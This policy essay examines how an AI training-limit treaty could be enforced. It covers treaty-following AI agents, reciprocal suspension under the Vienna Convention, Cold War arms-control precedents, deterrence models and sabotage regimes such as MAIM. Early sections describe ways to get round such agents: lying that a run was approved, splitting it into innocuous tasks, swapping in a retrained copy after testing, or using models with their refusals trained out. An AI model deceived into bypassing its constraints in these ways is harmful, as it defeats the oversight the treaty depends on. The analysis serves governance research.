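*Treaty-Following AI* proposes controlling what AI agents will do, whatever chips they run on. An agent is an AI system that can pursue a goal over many steps without detailed instructions. A treaty-following agent would carry out its user's orders unless they would break a particular treaty. If an American official told one to set up a training run on an undeclared cluster, it would compare the order with the treaty text and refuse. The paper calls this a "self-executing commitment mechanism" because the refusal would take effect without a response from any other government.

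The agents would need to interpret the treaty reliably. They could apply the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, or the parties could write special rules and appoint arbitrators for disputes. The paper also argues that a state should be legally responsible for its agents' actions, so that it could not escape blame by saying an AI had acted on its own. In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research could probably get the AI systems of the time to refuse. They thought this might be extremely difficult for future systems, because getting a highly capable AI to follow any rule dependably is an unsolved problem.

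Someone would also have to confirm that the agents in use were the ones that had passed the tests, because a government could submit a treaty-following model for testing and run a retrained copy elsewhere. The rival or an inspectorate would therefore need continuing evidence from the computers of the ministries and armed forces that used the agents. Those computers are among the things governments least want foreigners to see. Secure sections of a chip can in principle prove which program is running without revealing its data, but Ansari says that current versions do not work across many chips at once and that none is ready for checking a treaty.

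An honest agent can also be deceived. An engineer could tell it that both countries had approved the run, or split the work into harmless-looking jobs, such as repairing a cooling system and speeding up code. If the agent refused whenever it was unsure, it would block a lot of lawful work, and officials would demand an override, which a government that wanted to cheat would then use.

Treaty-following agents could still prevent some breaches. They might stop an official acting without permission, or avoid using a loophole nobody intended. A government that relied on them for most of its engineering would also have to reorganise that work before it could cheat, so more people would learn of the plan.

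But a government that decided to cheat could use human engineers, an older model, or a freely available one with the refusals trained out. The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not cover a private contractor's agents. The treaty could close part of this gap by combining the agents with locked chips that run only models both countries have approved, but a cluster of unlocked chips could still run any model.

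## What could a wronged great power do on its own?

A government that caught its rival training a forbidden model on unlocked chips could stop observing the treaty's limits itself, without waiting for a council, a chip supplier or an inspectorate. Lawyers call this reciprocal suspension, and no voting rule can block it. Threatening to suspend works if the violator wants the treaty more than the violation, which was true in only one of the three best-known arms control cases between Washington and Moscow. The wronged power could also sabotage or bomb the rival's computing cluster. Bombing would almost certainly be illegal, and a nuclear-armed rival might not believe the threat.

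### The right to stop complying

Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* entitles a state to suspend or end a two-state treaty, in whole or in part, if the other state commits a "material breach". A breach is material if it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. Failing to declare a small, idle cluster might not qualify, but a training run at ten times the limit would. The United States never ratified the convention but treats much of it as customary law, and China joined in 1997.

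When one party breaches a treaty with more than two parties, the others have three options. They can unanimously suspend or end the treaty. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party can also suspend its own performance if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The convention's drafters had disarmament in mind for this third option, but it would suit an AI treaty just as well, because the United States could not keep to a training limit towards Japan while ignoring it towards China. However, every other member would gain the same right, so one Chinese breach could let dozens of countries suspend their limits.

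Suspending a treaty is slow. Article 65 requires a state to notify the other parties and normally give them at least three months to object. In three months, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the rates given earlier, thirty times a limit of 10^25. The article makes an exception for "cases of special urgency", which any injured government would claim. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breaches, so the parties could avoid a dispute over urgency by, for example, allowing suspension 48 hours after inspectors confirm a violation or guards turn them away.

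Under Article 45, a government also loses the right to suspend the treaty over a breach if it knows about the breach and carries on as if it accepted the situation. This is why foreign ministries "reserve all rights" in writing even when they have no plans to leave.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted American and Soviet missile defences to keep each country vulnerable to the other's retaliation. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors. In 1983 the United States discovered a large inland radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

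Soviet diplomats said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in December 1986 a Soviet official privately conceded that the antenna's direction contradicted the treaty. *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, draws on a book by two former Soviet experts to explain the choice of site. A permitted site in the far north had terrible weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose one inland, largely to save money. Hardliners in Washington saw the decision as preparation for nuclear war.

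The United States did not suspend the treaty. It complained for five years in the treaty's joint commission and then increased the pressure. The *United States Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) declared that the radar made new agreements on strategic arms "impossible" and that the U.S. government would consider declaring a material breach. The refusal to sign new agreements was not absolute, because President Ronald Reagan had signed a treaty on shorter-range missiles the previous December while the radar was still standing.

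Soviet officials offered to dismantle the station if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. They dropped the condition in September 1989. On 23 October, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. Workers had begun taking it down by the following May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). The two countries signed the START treaty in July 1991.

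Shevardnadze told the parliament that giving up the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to the strategic arms agreement. He also said the Soviet Union could now demand answers about American radars in Greenland and England. The ABM Treaty also restrained Reagan's planned missile defences, which worried Soviet leaders far more than losing an unfinished radar. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power helped too, though he took more than four years to admit the violation.

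### Two treaties that did not recover

In December 1987 Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that the United States concluded in 2014 that Russia had developed a banned missile, later known as the 9M729. The United States protested for four years while keeping to the ban itself. On 4 December 2018, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared a material breach and gave Russia 60 days to comply. *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (Chin 2019) reports that Russia had deployed nearly 100 of the missiles in four battalions by January 2019.

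On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. President Vladimir Putin announced a "symmetrical" suspension the same day, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

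Neither the United States nor Russia had much reason to save the INF Treaty. Both disliked that it left China, which refused to join, free to build the banned missiles. Krepon suspects that Russian generals had wanted the missiles back since Gorbachev gave them up, and that the American withdrawal let Russia share the blame. He admits this is speculation. The countries within range of the missiles had no say, and the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, said they were "left sitting there."

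New START failed differently. From 2011 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with regular inspections and data exchanges. Both sides stopped the inspections during the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to keep to the limits. The United States called the suspension unlawful. It responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspectors, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

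Both countries mostly kept to the limits after verification collapsed. *The Aftermath*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that American officials found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, though Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. After 2022, the United States could no longer confirm that Russia was within that limit. Even without inspectors or a court, each country probably held back for fear that the other would add warheads too.

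New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits only as long as the United States did. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Putin, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but this falls far short of agreeing on limits.

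Gorbachev corrected the Soviet violation because he wanted things only the United States could give him. In 2019 the United States had nothing comparable to withhold, since Russia preferred its new missiles to the treaty. In 2023 Russia's main complaint was about Ukraine, so no American concession on nuclear inspections could have settled it.

Disputes over other issues could also disrupt an AI treaty. FAS notes that China suspended talks on strategic stability in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. In a similar dispute, China might stop AI inspections while promising to respect the training limits. Satellites and other intelligence gave the United States some idea of how many warheads Russia had deployed, but they cannot count the FLOP used in training. If the United States expelled Chinese inspectors in return, each country would have to guess whether the other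 was respecting the limits. It would be safer to let an injured party suspend its own training limits while inspections continued in both countries.

### Is losing the treaty enough of a punishment?

The American strategist Fred Iklé asked what should follow a violation in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?". He argued that even certain detection would not deter a government that thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*). Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought the injured country might hold back to protect other policies it cared about more.

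Iklé distinguished between military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the treaty and measures that go further. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent because a cheater wins if it escapes detection and is no worse off than without the treaty if it is caught. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating, the injured country had to show that it was ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race. Iklé did not think agreements were hopeless, since he later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

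Reciprocal suspension is restoration in Iklé's sense. His objection to restoration applied to Russia in 2019, because Russia was content without the INF Treaty. It applied much less to the Soviet Union in 1989, because losing the ABM Treaty would have been a serious punishment.

In the 1990s, scholars disagreed about how much punishment treaties need. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that when they fail, it is often because the wording is vague, they lack money or staff, or they need more time. The Chayeses therefore preferred reporting, technical help and persuasion to sanctions, which they thought were costly and seldom useful.

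George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance looks good partly because many treaties require little. They defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what governments would otherwise have done. Governments can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, a high compliance rate may only show that governments avoid signing treaties they would want to break.

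*A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) reports that most American complaints under the treaty concerned "gray" areas, and that the two governments settled several by agreeing on definitions. But five years of talks did not get the Krasnoyarsk radar removed, and the Soviet Union gave it up only after the United States made the next treaty depend on its removal.

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September is shallow, so good management should be enough for it. A ban on large training runs would be very deep, because it would stop work on which companies in both countries are spending enormous sums. Under such a treaty, a joint commission could deal with miscounted chips and late declarations, but a secret cluster would call for punishment.

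### When does the threat to quit deter?

A simple model shows how strong that punishment is. Suppose a treaty is worth v more to a party in each period than having no treaty. Cheating brings a one-time gain of G. The rival detects the cheating with probability q and, if it does, abandons the treaty for good after L periods. The party discounts future benefits by a factor of δ per period, so at δ = 0.9 a benefit of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

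From period L onwards, a detected cheat loses v in every period. The discounted losses are δ^L·v + δ^(L+1)·v + …, which add up to δ^L·v/(1−δ). The cheat suffers them only if the rival finds out, so complying is the better choice if

G < q·δ^L·v/(1−δ).

If v = 10, δ = 0.9, q = 0.8 and L = 1, the threat is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 10/0.1 = 72, so a gain of 20 is not worth the risk. All the numbers in this model are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

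Now add a 20% chance that cheating also produces a decisive lead in AI, worth 200, which lets the violator escape punishment. The expected gain rises to 20 + 0.2 × 200 = 60. The threat matters only in the other 80% of cases, so it falls to 0.8 × 72 = 57.6. Cheating now pays, though only just, and fairly small changes can reverse the result:

| Change to the example with a possible decisive lead | Expected gain | Threat | Does cheating pay? |
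|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 57.6 | Yes |
| The rival responds at once (L = 0) | 60 | 64 | No |
| Detection rises to 90% | 60 | 64.8 | No |
| The rival adds a one-time penalty of 10 | 60 | 63.4 | No |
| The chance of a decisive lead falls to 10% | 40 | 64.8 | No |
| The violator cares less about the future (δ = 0.8) | 60 | 25.6 | Yes |

The last row gives optimists about arms control good reason to worry. A leader who expects to lose office soon, or who thinks AI will settle the balance of power within a few years, has little interest in what a treaty will be worth in ten years. Better detection would barely help against such a leader, because with δ at 0.8, even certain detection and an immediate response would bring the threat to only 40.

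The model also assumes that the rival would leave for good. But the rival would lose its own v in every later period too, so after a breach both governments might prefer to repair the treaty. A violator that foresees this will take the threat less seriously. A temporary suspension is easier to believe. If it lasts T periods, the threat is q·δ^L·v·(1−δ^T)/(1−δ). A three-year suspension gives a threat of 19.5, just below the original gain of 20, and a four-year suspension gives 24.8.

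But four years without limits could do permanent damage. A country can withdraw extra missiles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty, but it cannot reliably recall a model once it has been copied. If superintelligence would kill everyone, as some people think, a suspension long enough to deter cheating might cause the disaster the treaty was meant to prevent.

The injured party could instead match the violation and then stop. Suppose China finds that an American cluster of 20,000 H100s has trained in secret for six months, performing about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. China could do the same amount in about five weeks on 100,000 H100s. It would catch up in compute, as long as the American lead had not already become decisive. But this would only restore the balance, so China would also need something like a forfeited deposit to leave the United States worse off than if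 it had complied.

### A treaty clause for sabotage and force

MIRI's 2025 drafts allow more than suspension. Under Article XII of the September draft, a party could take "protective actions" ranging from cyber operations to military attacks on AI facilities. The target must be developing superintelligence, or be about to, in violation of the treaty's limits. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party taking them should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council.

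The acting state must explain publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against such an action or treat it as aggression.

The promise not to retaliate is the weakest part, because a government that had just broken the treaty's main limit would have to keep it while a foreign power was attacking its data centres. Article XII also covers states that never joined the treaty, but a treaty cannot impose obligations on them without their consent under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention.

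The attacker would also judge its own evidence. Roberts notes that the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in 1998 and failed to persuade critics that the plant was involved in weapons work. An AI data centre would be even easier to misjudge from outside. An airstrike can't be undone if the accusation is false, whereas a suspended limit can be restored the next day. A protective clause should at least require that the accused has refused an inspection, although the attacker might say it had no time to ask for one.

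### Would the threat of sabotage keep rivals in line?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a deterrence regime based on sabotage that would not need a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. MAIM deters mainly by threatening to make the project fail, rather than by threatening terrible punishment after an attack, as nuclear deterrence does.

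*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes such a standoff as a possible default if governments do nothing else. The standoff would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and could disrupt it.

The most detailed criticism is in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis, who later helped write the November draft treaty. Deterrence needs a line that the rival can recognise and the deterrer can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as one. Abecassis objects that this line would come dangerously late, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but without inspections the deterrer would not know when to carry out the threat.

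Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a large project. In war games he took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI work, and both continued, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a related problem. A government loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try. This is close to Iklé's "tails we're even". To use invented numbers, if a secret project costs 10 and would be worth 60, it is worth trying unless sabotage stops it more than five times in six.

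Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that many of these complaints are about racing to superintelligence, which would tempt states into sabotage with or without their proposal. They think most forecasts leave months or years between automated research and superintelligence, enough time to respond. They also argue that deterrence can work even when the red lines are vague. For example, American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the grid.

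They reply to Rehman that MAIM would be useful even if a rival pressed on, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to buy time, but it is less convincing as an account of deterrence, because a rival that spends more on protection and carries on has not been deterred.

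Vagueness is also more dangerous for AI than for power grids. A blackout is obvious, whereas progress in automating research is hard to interpret even at a cooperative company, as METR found at Anthropic. A treaty would help because failing to declare a cluster or refusing inspectors entry crosses a much clearer line. Abecassis likewise recommends earlier lines that are easier to monitor, such as advanced chip production or large concentrations of compute.

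The threat of sabotage would also weaken as security improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to disrupt covertly, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile attacks alone, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals would see it as an escalation. But an AI treaty would need strong security to stop anyone from copying or stealing model weights, and that security could also make sabotage harder.

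### Would an attack be legal?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits using or threatening force against another state. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council, which the target could veto, and self-defence, which requires an armed attack. Some governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a state relying on that argument would still need to show that an attack was coming, and a training run is evidence only that a dangerous ability might exist later.

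Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance through AI could count as an act of war, and that norms will change once governments understand the danger. Norms might change, and the majority in the 1946 atomic talks also wanted to stretch self-defence to cover grave violations. But the best precedent weakens their argument. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, with the United States voting for the resolution.

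Writing consent to the use of force into the treaty would probably not solve this. The Charter would still prevail, and under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention a treaty is void if it conflicts with a norm from which no state may depart. Most lawyers count the ban on aggression as such a norm. The drafters could argue that states had agreed in advance to a narrow use of force, but the target would surely say it had withdrawn its agreement.

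The law on sabotage without physical damage is less settled. A state may respond to a breach with a proportionate breach of its own, known as a countermeasure, as long as it does not use force. A cyber operation that only paused a forbidden run might qualify, but one that destroyed equipment would be much harder to defend. Even if the attack were illegal, the Council could not punish China or the United States for it, because either could veto the punishment, just as it could if it had broken the treaty itself.

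### Would anyone attack a nuclear-armed state?

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development by force. Iran responded to the Israeli and American bombing of June 2025 by firing missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, but it had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so the strikes are weak evidence of what either would dare to do to the other.

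The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. In 1969, when China had a few weapons, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack. Both superpowers were far stronger than China at the time.

Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, though. In May 2025 India and Pakistan bombed each other's air bases, and in June Ukraine damaged Russian strategic bombers at their bases. None of these attacks led to nuclear war. But India and Pakistan stopped after four days, and Ukraine was already fighting off an invasion. A Chinese strike on a data centre in Texas would be a surprise attack on a country at peace, and American leaders could not be sure what would follow.

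Even a small risk of nuclear war would usually outweigh the benefit of using force. In the model above, the treaty was worth 10 a year, or 100 over its whole future. If nuclear war is a loss of 10,000 on the same scale, a 1% chance of it is as bad as losing the treaty altogether. A government would accept that risk only if it believed the rival's project threatened its survival. The threat of force might therefore be credible against an attempt to build superintelligence, but it would not be against a training run at twice the limit.

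An attack could also leave the attacker knowing less. Iran suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors after the 2025 strikes, which made its missing uranium harder to trace. A strike on a data centre could destroy the chips but not copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and the inspectors who might have looked for those copies would be gone.
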